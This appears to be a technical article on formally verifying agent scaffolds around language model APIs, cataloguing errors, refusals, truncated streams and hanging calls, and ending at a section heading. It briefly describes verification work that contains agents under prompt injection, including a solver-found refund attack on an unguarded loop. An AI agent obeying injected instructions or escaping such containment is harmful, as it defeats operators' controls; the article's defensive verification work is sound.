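# Errors, refusals, truncated streams and hanging calls as outcomes of a language model API

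## What a program receives when it calls a language model, and what a proof assumes

A language model API is a network service that accepts a request over HTTP and returns a language model's output. Programs that use such a service to carry out tasks, usually called agents, consist of the model and a scaffold, an ordinary program that sends requests, reads responses, runs tools and determines when to stop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) defines a scaffold as a control system wrapped around a base language model. A scaffold can be very simple. The one in *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of agents that resolve software issues with machine-checked proofs, takes one tool call at a time, returns the result to the model and repeats, for at most 250 steps.

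Researchers have begun to prove mathematically that scaffolds follow certain rules whatever the model produces. Their proofs replace the model with a component that may return anything. A real request can also raise an error, come back as a refusal, stop mid-sentence at a token limit, deliver part of a response and then break off, or never return at all. Whether such a proof holds for the deployed program depends on whether the substitute can do these things too.

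### Requests, responses and streams

A request includes a model name, a maximum number of output tokens (the word fragments a model produces one after another) and a list of the messages in the conversation so far. It may also list tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments.

A language model API returns a structured record. In the sample response in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the record has an identifier, the name of the model, a role, a list of content blocks and a field called `stop_reason`, which gives the reason generation ended. The first content block is a sentence about checking the weather in San Francisco. The second is a tool call, with its own identifier, the name of a tool (`get_weather`) and an object of arguments (the city and the unit of temperature).

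A tool call is only a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." For the most common kind of tool, the scaffold reads the name and arguments, runs the corresponding function, and puts the result into its next request under the call's identifier. The usual scaffold therefore loops as long as the stop reason is `tool_use`. On any other stop reason the loop exits, and the application has to handle the outcome. If the tool itself fails, the scaffold can mark the result as an error and send it back, and the model can then try something else. If a request to the model fails, only the scaffold's own code can respond.

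The service can also stream a response as a series of small named events over one open connection. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* sets out their order. The first event contains an empty message whose stop reason is null. Each content block then has a start event, usually several deltas (fragments to append), and a stop event. An event near the end fills in the stop reason, and a final event closes the message. In Anthropic's weather example, the tool call starts with the name `get_weather` and an empty object for the arguments. The arguments then arrive as six fragments of text, the first of them empty, with one break in the middle of the word "Francisco".

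Two details of this order matter for a proof. The placeholder for the arguments is a well-formed object, so a tool call that has barely begun can look like a tool call without arguments. The stop reason arrives after the last block has closed, so a scaffold reading the stream receives what looks like a complete tool call before it receives the reason generation ended. Errors can also occur inside the stream. Anthropic's example is an overload error, which a request without streaming would receive as an HTTP status code, but which here interrupts a response that had started normally.

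A *call* is one request from the scaffold to a model API, together with everything the scaffold can observe as a result, including silence. An *outcome* is one of the ways a call can end, or fail to end, as the scaffold observes it.

### A five-line scaffold

The following scaffold keeps a record of each task and handles it with a single tool call.

```
record(task, "open")
response  = call(model, task, tools)
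tool_call = read(response)
run(tool_call)
record(task, "closed: done")
```

A task can close in one of three states: done if the tool ran, declined if the model refused, and failed for everything else. The version above can record only "done". Its operator wants two properties to hold. First, no tool should run on output that the model did not finish, because a delete command whose path was cut off after the first directory would remove far more than intended. Second, every task should end in one of the three recorded states, so that none stays open unattended.

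### An arbitrary component in place of the model

*Right to History* (2026), which describes a trusted kernel for recording what agents do, gives the usual reasons for not verifying the model along with the rest of the system: agents driven by language models are nondeterministic, nobody can verify them formally, and they may produce arbitrary output. A proof about average behaviour would need the model's token probabilities, but Metere (2026) points out in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* that closed-weight models do not expose them.

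A proof is also stronger when it does not rely on the model. *Containment Verification* (2026), which uses the verification language Dafny, places the model, the prompts, the training process and the strategy for choosing actions outside the trusted base, the set of components the proof assumes are correct. Such a proof still holds if the model is replaced or attacked. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) treats the model's proposal in each turn as a free input, so that a proof covers even a model that obeys instructions planted in a tool's result. Shashank tested this on an agent for an online store's returns desk. A guarded scaffold of 91 lines enforced eight of nine checkable rules for every possible output of the model, and broke the ninth because two of the store's rules contradicted each other. A plain loop without guards enforced none of the nine, and the first attack the solver found was a $406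 refund in the opening turn.

Verification tools for ordinary programs have long used this device. They offer a function that can return any value of a given type, and the tool then has to check the program for all of them. *Modeling with Non-determinism*, part of the manual for the C verifier ESBMC, shows three such integers and an assertion that the squares of the first two never add up to the square of the third. ESBMC finds a counterexample with the values 252, 561 and 615.

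That example illustrates demonic choice, a worst-case reading of nondeterminism in which a property counts as proved only if it holds for every possible value. Nearly all triples satisfy the assertion, but it cannot be proved because one triple violates it.

A sound abstraction is a simplified model of a component that allows every behaviour the real component can show, so anything proved about the model also holds for the component. "Any whole number from 0 to 10" is a sound abstraction of a die, but "any whole number from 1 to 5" is not, because it leaves out 6. An abstraction that allows too much may lead a verifier to raise false alarms, such as a warning about a die that shows 9, while one that allows too little produces proofs that are false of the real component.

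A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "no payment without approval". A finite part of a run can refute it, in this case the part up to the first unapproved payment. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "every request gets an answer". No finite part of a run can refute that claim, because the answer may still come. The first property of the five-line scaffold is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

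A related distinction applies to programs that are supposed to finish. A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it ends, and totally correct if it also ends. A loop that runs forever is therefore partially correct for any specification. The five-line scaffold would be partially correct if the task's record were closed whenever the program ended, and totally correct if the program also did end.

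Suppose someone verifies the scaffold by replacing the call with a function that returns an arbitrary string, and adds a branch that records the task as failed if the string contains no valid tool call. Both properties can then be proved, provided that the tool itself returns. Every run reaches a closing record because the function always returns a string. The first property holds vacuously, because the function has no way to mark a string as unfinished. When the program is in service, the API becomes overloaded and the second line raises an exception, so the remaining lines do not run and the task stays open. Every step of the proof was valid, but the arbitrary string was not a sound abstraction of the call. Demonic choice did not help, because it selects the worst outcome in the model, and the model did not include exceptions. ESBMC's arbitrary-value functions have the same limit, because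 each returns a value of its type and has no side effects.

### What the adversary may do in the agent-skills proof

Metere's paper, dated 26 May 2026, is a good example of the approach because it states explicitly what stands in for the model. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent, with a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as reading files under a certain path or transferring money. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argued that a runtime should stop asking a human to approve a skill's irreversible actions only once someone has verified the skill, but it gave no method for the highest level of verification, a machine-checked proof. The later paper supplies a method, which aims to prove capability containment, meaning that every capability in a session's trace belongs to the declared set.

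Metere splits the system into scripts and a model. The scripts are deterministic programs, and a static analyser computes an upper bound on what they can do. Metere treats the model as a "non-deterministic adversary" and does not represent its internal state. The model reads the skill's text, the system prompt, the user's turns and earlier tool output, then emits one of three things: a tool-call envelope (an operation, its arguments and some reasoning), a plain message to the user, or the end of its turn. The only assumption about the model that the verification requires is that the runtime can intercept every envelope before it reaches an outside interface.

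Within those limits, the adversary may emit any envelope at any point. A typed dispatch function rejects every envelope whose capability is undeclared, so the adversary's possible effects on the outside world can be represented by one symbol for each declared capability and one for everything else. A bounded search then looks for a sequence of moves that would change the world without a matching entry in the audit log. With ten capabilities and eight envelopes, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences. Metere puts the typical bound at around 100 envelopes, which requires a solver. The default implementation enumerates sequences one by one and can handle only short ones.

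The argument supports a somewhat weaker claim than the theorem states, namely that no undeclared capability is executed. The trace by definition includes denied envelopes, so an adversary violates containment just by requesting an undeclared capability, even though the dispatch function denies the request.

Metere's model leaves out failed and unfinished calls, since none of its three emissions represents an API error, an envelope that broke off partway or a call that never returns. The abstract lists refusal as the only residual outside the guarantee, and Metere writes that a runtime check catches it at the end of the session. The section on residuals lists three different ones: leaks through plain messages, changes in the world between approval and execution, and operators under pressure to approve. It is hard to see how the check would catch a refusal, because it compares a run's observable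 side effects with the approved and executed entries in the audit log. A session in which the language model declined to act has neither, so the two agree and the check passes.

The design assumes that every call to the model returns an answer, but it does provide for failure elsewhere. In the companion paper, the runtime writes an error record if an approved action fails, for instance because the network is down, and it treats a request for human approval as denied if it times out without a reply.

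This omission does little harm to capability containment, because a call that fails or hangs adds no capability to the trace, and a safety property that held up to that point still holds. The result does not carry over to the five-line scaffold. A truncated envelope may still name a declared capability, pass the dispatch function and run with the wrong arguments without violating containment. Containment would also hold if the call never returned and the task stayed open forever. Metere also assumes that the runtime is correct, but the runtime would have to include the code that handles failed calls.

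### Where "arbitrary" stops in other proofs

This focus on safety is widespread. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it by the finite trace it produces. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves its theorem by induction on the length of a finite trace. Such arguments show that nothing bad happens in the first *n* steps, for every *n*, but they don't show that step *n* + 1 will occur.

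*Containment Verification* replaces the model's output with an arbitrary action of the right type. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) replaces the model with an arbitrary computable function that takes a prompt and outputs a program, and states that it does not model the model's nondeterminism. Retrying a failed request could therefore never help, because a function gives the same output for the same input. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) comes closest to allowing other outcomes. It combines model outputs, random numbers, clock readings and the order in which agents take turns into one finite or infinite sequence of responses over an unspecified alphabet. That alphabet could include errors, and a finite sequence can run out, but all the consultations the paper lists return an answer.

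*L3M* (2026), a harness written in the proof assistant Lean, makes the assumption explicit. It treats the model, every tool result and the contents of every repository as untrusted, but its trusted base includes the model provider's API and the Linux kernel. The harness therefore allows for any text from the model but relies on the API to deliver it.

The formal methods don't force this choice. Shashank's agent proofs let the model make any proposal in every turn but give it no way to fail. For ordinary functions, however, Shashank gives each invocation an outcome code: zero for a normal return, one number for each listed exception, another for any other exception or for no answer within the time limit, and a last one for a value of the wrong type. A model call could have an outcome code too, with more possible values, because a response can also be a refusal or half a tool call. Before anyone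 can list those values, or judge a proof that claims to hold for arbitrary model behaviour, they must decide what "arbitrary" has to cover.

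## Listing every outcome from the provider's documentation

Returning an arbitrary string is only one way a call can end. Providers document most of the others, but across several pages. A practical way to collect them is to follow a call through four layers, in the order the scaffold reaches them. At each layer, the person building the model notes every way the call can end, what the scaffold detects, and whether any output comes with it.

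The first distinction is whether an HTTP response reaches the scaffold at all. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, some networks drop idle connections after a variable time, so a long request can fail or time out without any response from the service. The scaffold then either gets a connection error from its client library or keeps waiting. Either way, it receives no output, though the model may have produced some.

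If a response arrives, it starts with an HTTP status, a three-digit code. Codes in the 400s generally mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s a problem with the service. Anthropic sends its errors as a JSON record with a type and a message. Its SDK, the client library for developers, turns that record into an exception.

The third layer exists only for streamed responses. For these, a status of 200 shows only that the stream opened, so the list also needs entries for errors that arrive as events, like the overload error described earlier, and for a connection that breaks before the closing event.

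Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes stop reasons, which are part of a successful response with valid content, from errors, which belong to failed requests. Several stop reasons still leave the scaffold without a usable answer.

One documentation page per layer rarely lists every outcome. Google's *API errors*, a table of common error codes for the Gemini models, has no row for status 402, but Google's *Troubleshooting guide* lists 402, apparently the code for depleted prepaid credits, among those a program should not retry. The possible outcomes also depend on which operation the scaffold uses. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies, has two streaming operations. AWS's *ResponseStream*, which covers one of them, lists a model timeout among the events that can arrive inside the stream. AWS's *ConverseStreamOutput*, which covers the other,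 does not list a timeout.

### The outcomes of four APIs

The table covers Anthropic's Messages API, the Response object described in OpenAI's *Get a model response*, AWS Bedrock's *ConverseStream* operation with the stop reasons listed in *MessageStopEvent*, and the closest Gemini equivalents.

| Layer | Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI (Response object) | Bedrock | Gemini | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
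| Connection | No response | connection error or silence | connection error or silence | connection error or silence | connection error or silence | none |
| Status | Request rejected | 400, 401, 402, 403, 404, 409, 413 | `invalid_prompt`, image errors and others | 400, 403, 404 | 400, 402, 403, 404 | none |
| Status | Rate or spending limit | 429, sometimes 400 | `rate_limit_exceeded` | 429 | 429 | none |
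| Status | Overloaded or unavailable | 529 | no separate code | 503, or 429 if the model is not ready | 503; on Google Cloud also 429 or 500 | none |
| Status | Internal or model error | 500 | `server_error` | 500, 424 | 500 | none |
| Status | Timeout at the server | `timeout_error` with 504, 500 or another code | `vector_store_timeout` | 408 | 504 | none |
| Stream | Error after a 200 | `error` event | `response.failed` or `error` event | one of five exception events | none listed | none or partial |
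| Stream | Broken stream | no closing event | no closing event | no closing event | body ends early | none or partial |
| Stop reason | Normal end | `end_turn`, `stop_sequence` | `completed` | `end_turn`, `stop_sequence` | `STOP` | complete, sometimes empty |
| Stop reason | Tool call | `tool_use` | a function call in the output | `tool_use` | a function call in the content | complete |
| Stop reason | Output limit | `max_tokens` | `max_output_tokens`, `max_messages` | `max_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` | partial |
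| Stop reason | Context window full | `model_context_window_exceeded` | no separate value | `model_context_window_exceeded` | 500 if the input is too long | partial; none with a 500 |
| Stop reason | Interrupted turn | `pause_turn` | `steered` | no separate value | no separate value | partial |
| Stop reason | Malformed output | no separate value | no separate value | `malformed_model_output`, `malformed_tool_use` | `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` and others | unspecified |
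| Stop reason | Refused or filtered | `refusal` | refusal text, `content_filter` or a policy error | `guardrail_intervened`, `content_filtered` | blocked prompt, `SAFETY` and others | none or partial |
| Any | Unknown | anything else | anything else | anything else | anything else | assume any |

The OpenAI column lists only codes inside the Response object. OpenAI also sends HTTP status codes when it returns no such object, and the table for a scaffold that calls OpenAI directly needs rows for those too. Fourteen of the 21 error codes that OpenAI defines for the object concern images. A model of a text-only scaffold could leave these 14 out, but the proof would then have to show that the scaffold never sends an image.

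An OpenAI error code can arrive after part of the output. *Responses API streaming*, a guide that a user posted on OpenAI's developer forum, covers 53 event types. Four of them end a stream: `response.completed`, `response.incomplete`, `response.failed`, and a separate `error` event for faults in the stream itself. Any of the last three can arrive after the scaffold has received some text.

The five exceptions inside a Bedrock stream are an internal error, a model streaming error, an unavailable service, throttling and a validation error. AWS gives an HTTP status for each, such as 429 for throttling, but the response carrying the exception has already started with a 200, so a scaffold that looks for throttling only in the HTTP status will miss it. Even a validation error, which one would expect before any output, can appear inside the stream.

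A broken connection produces no event, so a list of event types will not include it. Some libraries do report it. Doofinder's LlmComposer, for example, raises the exception *LlmComposer.Providers.Bedrock.HttpClient.StreamError* if the connection fails or stalls after the response headers have arrived, so the calling program can tell a truncated body from a normal end.

### One status code, several causes

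A list of HTTP statuses is not a full list of outcomes at the second layer, because one status can have causes that need different handling. For example, Anthropic's API returns a 429 when a scaffold exceeds a rate limit, which usually clears soon, and also when the organization reaches the monthly spending cap of its usage tier. Anthropic states that the spending-cap 429 has no `retry-after` header and that requests keep failing until access resumes. A spending limit set by the customer normally produces a 400, which is also the status for a malformed request. However, a limit on the workspace for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can produce a 429.

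These errors can break the rule that every task must close. For example, a scaffold that waits out every 429 as if it were a rate limit could keep a task open until the organization's spending cap resets. The errors don't risk breaking the rule that no tool runs on unfinished output, because none of them delivers any output.

Google's codes also overlap. Google sends 429 for too many requests, too many tokens or too much spending. For Google Cloud, *Generative AI on Vertex AI inference API errors* (August 2025) also lists overload of capacity shared with other customers as a cause of 429. Google Cloud's *API errors* lists temporary overload as a cause of 500 too, but Google's example of a 500 for the Gemini API is an input that is too long. Waiting may resolve an overload, but an input that is too long will probably keep failing until the scaffold shortens it or switches to another model.

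Bedrock uses 429 both for an exceeded account quota and for a model that is not ready to serve requests. It uses 424 for errors while processing the model and for errors while streaming. One cause can also have several codes. Anthropic's `timeout_error` usually comes with status 504, but it comes with 500 if the request reaches the server's time limit before the response starts. A scaffold that matches on the status alone would classify the timeout with status 500 as an internal error. Each outcome's entry should therefore include the error type as well as the status, and the entry for the spending cap should also record whether the `retry-after` header is present.

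Some errors depend on what the scaffold sends. With Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the API rejects a request that forces the model to call a tool. A scaffold that relied on forced tool calls would get a 400 on every request after someone changed its configuration to use one of these models. With the newest models, the API also checks whether the conversation before a reasoning block has changed since the model produced that block. If it has, the request can fail with a 400, and resending the same history fails again.

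A proof could exclude validation errors by showing that the scaffold never sends a request the provider would reject. The proof would then depend on the provider's current validation rules, which change between models. Keeping rejection as a possible outcome is usually less work, because the scaffold needs a handler for it anyway.

A status code can come from servers other than the provider's. When a request exceeds the Messages API's 128 MB size limit, the 413 comes from Cloudflare, a network company whose machines receive requests before Anthropic's do. Other machines on the route may format errors differently from Anthropic, so an error body that the scaffold cannot parse also belongs in the list.

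### Successful responses without a finished answer

The easiest outcomes to miss, such as the empty response, have a status of 200 and look normal. Anthropic documents responses that have no content and end with `end_turn`, the stop reason for a natural end. They are two or three tokens long and tend to follow tool results. One cause is a scaffold that always adds text right after a tool result. The model continues this pattern from the history by ending its turn so that the user can speak. Sending the empty response back does not help. Anthropic recommends removing the extra text and, if that fails, adding a new user message that asks the model to continue.

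In the five-line scaffold, an empty response has no tool call to run and no refusal to record, so the scaffold has to close the task as failed. A scaffold that treated `end_turn` as success would record the task as done.

A response can also be incomplete because the API paused the turn. Anthropic runs server tools, such as web search, on its own machines in a loop that is not visible to the scaffold. By default, the loop stops after ten iterations, and the API returns a response with the stop reason `pause_turn`. The content is valid, but the model has not finished. To let it continue, the scaffold sends the content back unchanged, with the same tools and no new user message.

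Anthropic's sample code for paused turns makes at most five requests and then returns the last response, which may still be paused, so code that calls this helper must check the stop reason again. Anthropic's sample of the usual tool-use loop applies the label "final response" to whatever response ends the loop, but that could also be a paused turn, a refusal, truncated text or an empty message.

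Even `tool_use` has two forms. If the model calls a server tool and one of the scaffold's own tools together, the API returns before it has run the server tool. The only sign is a server tool call without a matching result block. The scaffold must return only the results for its own tools. If it adds text after them while the server tool is waiting, the next request fails with a 400. A loop that always follows this rule doesn't need to detect the waiting tool, but a list of outcomes with a single `tool_use` entry would not show why the rule matters.

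Bedrock adds two stop reasons for faulty output, `malformed_model_output` and `malformed_tool_use`. AWS doesn't define them or say what content comes with them, so the model of the call should allow for anything from an empty message to something that resembles a tool call. They are useful because they show a scaffold that the service has already found a fault. Anthropic's seven stop reasons include no equivalent, so a scaffold that calls Anthropic directly has to find such faults itself.

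Gemini has more values of this kind. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* defines `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` as an invalid function call by the model. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* adds finish reasons for a tool call in a request that enabled no tools, too many consecutive tool calls, a malformed response, and a missing thought signature, which is data that belongs to the model's earlier reasoning. Manifest's *Google Gemini errors*, a page by a company that routes agents' requests to model providers, lists a missing thought signature as a 400 error. The same scaffold mistake may therefore appear as either a finish reason in a response or an HTTP error.

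Other Gemini responses lack the fields that a scaffold expects. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response gives the reason in `promptFeedback` and has no list of candidate answers, according to Google Cloud. If a filter blocks the answer, there is a candidate with a finish reason but no content. A scaffold that reads the first candidate's text without checking that it exists would probably raise an exception, even though the HTTP request succeeded. The finish reason for a normal end can also be ambiguous, since `STOP` covers both a natural end and a stop sequence that the developer chose, according to the Gemini definitions in React Native Firebase, a library for mobile apps.

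One request to OpenAI's API can lead to more than one response. A program connected over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, can send new input while the model is still responding. The current response then stops at a safe boundary and counts as incomplete, with `steered` as the reason. The server can create a successor response that uses the new input without a further request. A scaffold that treats every incomplete response as a failure and repeats the task could therefore have two attempts running at once.

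### Why the list stays open

A list of outcomes from a provider's documentation cannot be final. Anthropic warns that it may add error types over time. When OpenAI blocks a response for apparent misalignment, the error can include a category, such as a potentially unintended data transfer, and OpenAI requires clients to accept categories it has not listed.

The set of outcomes can also change even if the scaffold's code stays the same. Since Claude 4.5, Anthropic's models can stop with `model_context_window_exceeded` by default. Earlier models do this only if the request includes a beta header. An operator who replaces an old model name with a newer one therefore adds an outcome that the original proof may not cover.

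The list needs an "unknown" outcome at every layer for anything that no named entry matches. A response either arrives or does not, and if it arrives, its status code, events and stop reason are each either known or unknown. These catch-all entries keep the list exhaustive even if a provider adds a new value. The unknown outcome has to allow for any content, which may be nothing, half a sentence or a well-formed tool call, and the scaffold should run none of it.

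New error types are less dangerous than new stop reasons, because an unfamiliar error type still comes with a status in the 400s or 500s, so the scaffold can detect the failure. A new stop reason comes inside a successful response. Anthropic's sample handler for stop reasons has branches for five of the values and a default branch for `end_turn` "and other cases", which returns the text as the answer. If Anthropic added another stop reason for unfinished output, this code would present that output as complete. Handling `end_turn` explicitly and reserving the default branch for unknown values is safer. Some client libraries convert the stop reason to a fixed set of constants and may raise an exception when a new value arrives. The scaffold then receives the unknown outcome as a library error.

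A catch-all entry does not help if the service uses a known value incorrectly. In September 2025 a user of OpenAI's forum reported such a case in *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*. The user had asked GPT-5 what a cell is and limited the response to 200 tokens. The answer broke off after the words "Jail: A small room", but its status was `completed`, and the `incomplete_details` field, which should give the reason for an incomplete response, was empty. The recorded usage was 180 output tokens, so a scaffold that compared this count with the limit would also have missed the truncation.

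A second user repeated the test and got the same result with `gpt-5`, while `gpt-5-mini` returned the correct reason. OpenAI had not replied in the thread by October 2025, and it is unclear whether the fault still exists. Reports from two users in one forum thread are weak evidence about today's service, but they show that a proof which takes `completed` to mean the response is complete relies on an assumption about the provider, which it should state.

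### Libraries between the provider and the scaffold

Many scaffolds call the model through a library that offers one interface for several providers, so they never receive a provider's own values. One such library is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect turns Anthropic's `refusal` into the stop reason `content_filter`. A separate field still records that a classifier declined the request, but a program that checks only the stop reason can't detect this.

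By default, Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output. The agent usually stops, and the task typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. An evaluator can choose to receive an exception instead, but that exception can be lost if the scaffold runs in the same process as Inspect and catches all exceptions around its API calls.

The *StopReason* type in the agent framework Strands Agents has separate values for a refusal, filtered content and an intervention by a guardrail (a safety policy that stops generation). Seven of its 16 named values describe the agent program rather than the model, such as a cancellation, an interruption for human input or a limit on the number of turns. The type also accepts any other string, so a program that uses it needs a branch for unknown values.

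The same outcome name can have different meanings in an agent framework and in the provider's API. Strands Agents describes `modelContextWindowExceeded` as input that exceeded the context window. In Anthropic's API, `model_context_window_exceeded` means that the response filled the window, and the scaffold receives the part that fitted. A developer who writes a handler from the Strands description might assume there is no output to process.

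Other libraries merge outcomes. LangChain4j's *Enum Class FinishReason*, from a Java library, reduces every ending to one of five values: a normal stop, the length limit, a tool call, content filtering or "other". A paused turn has no value of its own. Featherless' *FinishReason* keeps four values, but its agent loop continues whenever a response contains tool calls, whatever the finish reason. Anthropic documents responses that reach the token limit in the middle of a tool call, so the finish reason and the presence of tool calls can conflict, although Featherless remarks that they "agree in practice".

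Even a provider's own SDK changes the list of possible outcomes. Anthropic's SDK raises an error if a request without streaming is likely to take longer than ten minutes, so a scaffold can receive an error for a request that was never sent. The SDK also retries some failures twice by default, so a single exception can represent three failed requests.

The list should therefore describe the interface that the scaffold's code reads. A developer can start from the provider's table and trace each row through the library to the value or exception it produces. If several rows produce the same value, the scaffold's handler has to be right for all of them. In Inspect, for example, a handler for `content_filter` must also be right for Anthropic's refusals. The list also needs rows for the library's own outcomes, such as a cancelled run. A scaffold that switches to another library, or from Anthropic's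 own API to Bedrock, needs a new list even if it uses the same Claude model. AWS documents nine stop reasons, which include neither `refusal` nor `pause_turn`. If AWS's list is complete, a refusal by Claude must reach the scaffold under some other name.

### How often calls fail

The providers' error references don't include error rates. Manifest reports that over a 30-day period, 120 teams received a 429 from Gemini, 42 received a 400 for a missing thought signature, and 40 received a 503 for an overloaded model. The total of 202 affected teams is the sum of these counts, so it may include some teams more than once. The figures cover only one company's customers, and Manifest does not say how many requests those teams made. They show that agents run into these errors, but they are not enough to calculate a reliable failure rate per call for 2025 or 2026.

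A proof under demonic choice does not need the rate of each outcome, because it must hold for every listed outcome, however rare. Rates matter for other decisions, such as how much capacity to buy or which handler to test first. An operator can measure them by logging each outcome at the interface where the scaffold reads it. The log will also show how often outcomes fall under the "unknown" entry, and these outcomes are a sign that the list needs an update.

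## Writing the outcomes into the formal model of a call

A verifier needs a definition of every result a call can have and a rule for where the program goes after each one, so it cannot work directly with a table of status codes and stop reasons. Most scaffolds handle several of the outcomes that providers document in the same way, so a formal model can start with six kinds of result and one case for a call that hangs.

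### An outcome type

The six kinds of result form one data type:

```
type Outcome =
    Complete(output)
  | Truncated(output)
  | Refused(output)
  | Paused(output)
  | Failed(output, error)
  | Unknown(output)
```

Each case carries any output the scaffold received. `Failed` needs an output field as well as an error because an error can interrupt a stream after some text has arrived. Without that field, the formal model could not represent a scaffold that has received only part of a tool call when the error occurs. The rule that no tool runs on unfinished output would then hold trivially for such a run, because the formal model would contain no output for a tool to run on.

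| Case | Provider outcomes it covers | Output | How it reaches the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Complete` | normal end, tool call | any, including none | returned |
| `Truncated` | output limit, full context window, broken stream | none or partial | returned or raised |
| `Refused` | refusal, content filter, guardrail | none or partial | returned or raised |
| `Paused` | interrupted turn | partial | returned |
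| `Failed` | connection error, rejected request, rate limit, overload, internal error, server timeout, error event in a stream | none or partial | usually raised |
| `Unknown` | malformed output, anything unlisted | any | returned or raised |
| (divergence) | silence | none or partial | never |

`Complete` means only that the provider reported the response as finished. It covers the empty responses that Anthropic documents and would cover the GPT-5 answer that broke off after a few words with the status `completed`. The code that sorts responses into the six cases is part of the scaffold, so someone has to verify it or add it to the trusted base.

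A value of type `Outcome` exists only once the call has ended, so the type has no case for a call that diverges, meaning one that never returns and never raises an error. Formal models often write ⊥, pronounced "bottom", for a computation that produces no value.

The type also doesn't specify how an outcome reaches the scaffold. Inspect, for example, can return a refusal as ordinary output or raise an exception for it, and the program continues at a different line in each case. The formal model therefore needs three more definitions for a request *q*. `Ret(q)` is the set of outcomes the call may return, `Exc(q)` is the set it may raise as exceptions, and `Div(q)` is true if the call may never end.

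These definitions can depend on the request, for example by leaving out image errors when the request has no images. They should not depend on the outcome of an earlier identical request, because a retry can succeed after the first attempt fails.

### A rule for two kinds of exit

Edsger Dijkstra's weakest precondition is a standard tool for reasoning backwards through a program. For a statement S and a condition Q, `wp(S, Q)` is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees S will end with Q true. For example, `wp(x := x + 1, x > 10)` is `x > 9`.

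A statement that can raise an exception has two exits, so it needs two postconditions. The rule for a model call is then:

```
wp(r := call(q), Q, X) =
      not Div(q)
  and for every o in Ret(q):  Q[r := o]
  and for every o in Exc(q):  X[e := o]
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- `r := call(q)` sends the request `q` and stores a returned outcome in the variable `r`.
- `Q` is the normal postcondition, which must hold if the call returns.
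- `X` is the exceptional postcondition, which must hold if the call raises an exception. The variable `e` stands for the exception.
- `o` is one particular outcome, such as `Truncated("Dear Ms")`.
- `Q[r := o]` is the condition Q with `o` written in place of `r`, and `X[e := o]` works the same way.
- `not Div(q)` requires that the call cannot run forever.

The words "for every" express demonic choice, so one outcome that violates its postcondition makes the whole condition false, however rare that outcome is. The rule also assumes that the call changes no scaffold variable except `r` or `e`.

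Three more rules are enough for the examples below:

```
wp(S; T, Q, X)           =  wp(S, wp(T, Q, X), X)
wp(try S catch T, Q, X)  =  wp(S, Q, wp(T, Q, X))
wp(assert P, Q, X)       =  P and Q
```

In a sequence, T runs only if S ends normally. If S raises an exception, the program skips T, so X must hold immediately. In a `try` statement, the handler T runs after an exception in S, so S then has to establish only the conditions T requires. An assertion adds a condition that must hold at that point in the program.

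Exceptional postconditions have a long history in program checkers for Java. *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino and colleagues) introduced ESC/Java, a tool that finds common programming errors at compile time. Programmers write down their design decisions as annotations, and the tool translates the annotated program into logical formulas for an automatic theorem prover. *Efficient weakest preconditions* (Leino, 2004) uses weakest preconditions to explain how ESC/Java generates these formulas. Its successor, ESC/Java2, also uses a simplified variant of this calculus, according to Schreiner's *Extended Static Checking with ESC/Java2*.

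The reference for ESC/Java's annotations is the manual by Leino, Nelson and Saxe (2000), in *ESC/Java User's Manual*. ESC/Java's keyword for an exceptional postcondition is `exsures`. The Java Modeling Language (JML), a specification language for Java, uses `signals` for the same purpose. In JML, a contract for a method that handles one task could look like this:

```
//@ ensures status(task) != OPEN;
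//@ signals (Exception e) status(task) != OPEN;
void handle(Task task)
```

The `ensures` line applies if the method returns, and the `signals` line applies if it throws an exception. A `signals` clause restricts the state in which the method may throw, without requiring it to throw. A contract with only the `ensures` line doesn't cover exceptions, so a method could satisfy it and still leave a task open whenever the API is overloaded. Anyone judging a claimed verification should therefore check whether the specification mentions exceptional exits.

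### The task that stays open

The earlier example, in which an arbitrary string stood in for the call, can now go through the calculation. This is the scaffold with the added branch for strings that contain no valid tool call:

```
record(task, "open")
response = call(model, task, tools)
if has_tool_call(response):
    run(tool_call)
    record(task, "closed: done")
else:
    record(task, "closed: failed")
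```

Let `Closed` mean that the task's record is not "open". The operator wants `Closed` to hold at every exit, so Q and X are both `Closed`. We assume that the tool always returns and that writing a record never fails.

The calculation works backward from the end of the program. Both branches finish by writing a closing record, so the condition needed just after the call is `true`. If the call can return any string and do nothing else, then `Exc(q)` is empty and `Div(q)` is false. The condition needed before the call is then "for every string, true", which simplifies to `true`. The first line adds no further condition, so the program satisfies the property from every starting state.

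If `Exc(q)` instead contains a single outcome, an overload error with no output, the condition after the call is still `true`, but the third part of the rule now requires X to hold at the moment of the exception. The condition needed before the call becomes `Closed`. The line before the call sets the record to "open", so the condition at the start of the program is that "open" differs from "open", which is false for every starting state. The verifier rejects the program and can report a two-step counterexample in which the scaffold opens the task and the call then raises an exception.

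No returned string could have produced this counterexample. In the string model, only one edge leads out of the call, and it goes to the `if`. Every string follows that edge, whether it is empty, half a JSON object or the text "overloaded". The string determines which branch the program takes at the `if`, but both branches close the task. The exception adds an edge from the call straight to the program's exit, skipping both closing records.

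Representing the failure by a special string makes the model misleading. In the model, the scaffold would find no tool call in that string and record the task as failed, whereas the deployed program leaves the task open. A value can stand for an exception only if the model also adds a branch that exits the program when the value appears. An outcome code like Shashank's can be used this way if the verifier adds that branch.

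### What divergence does to a proof

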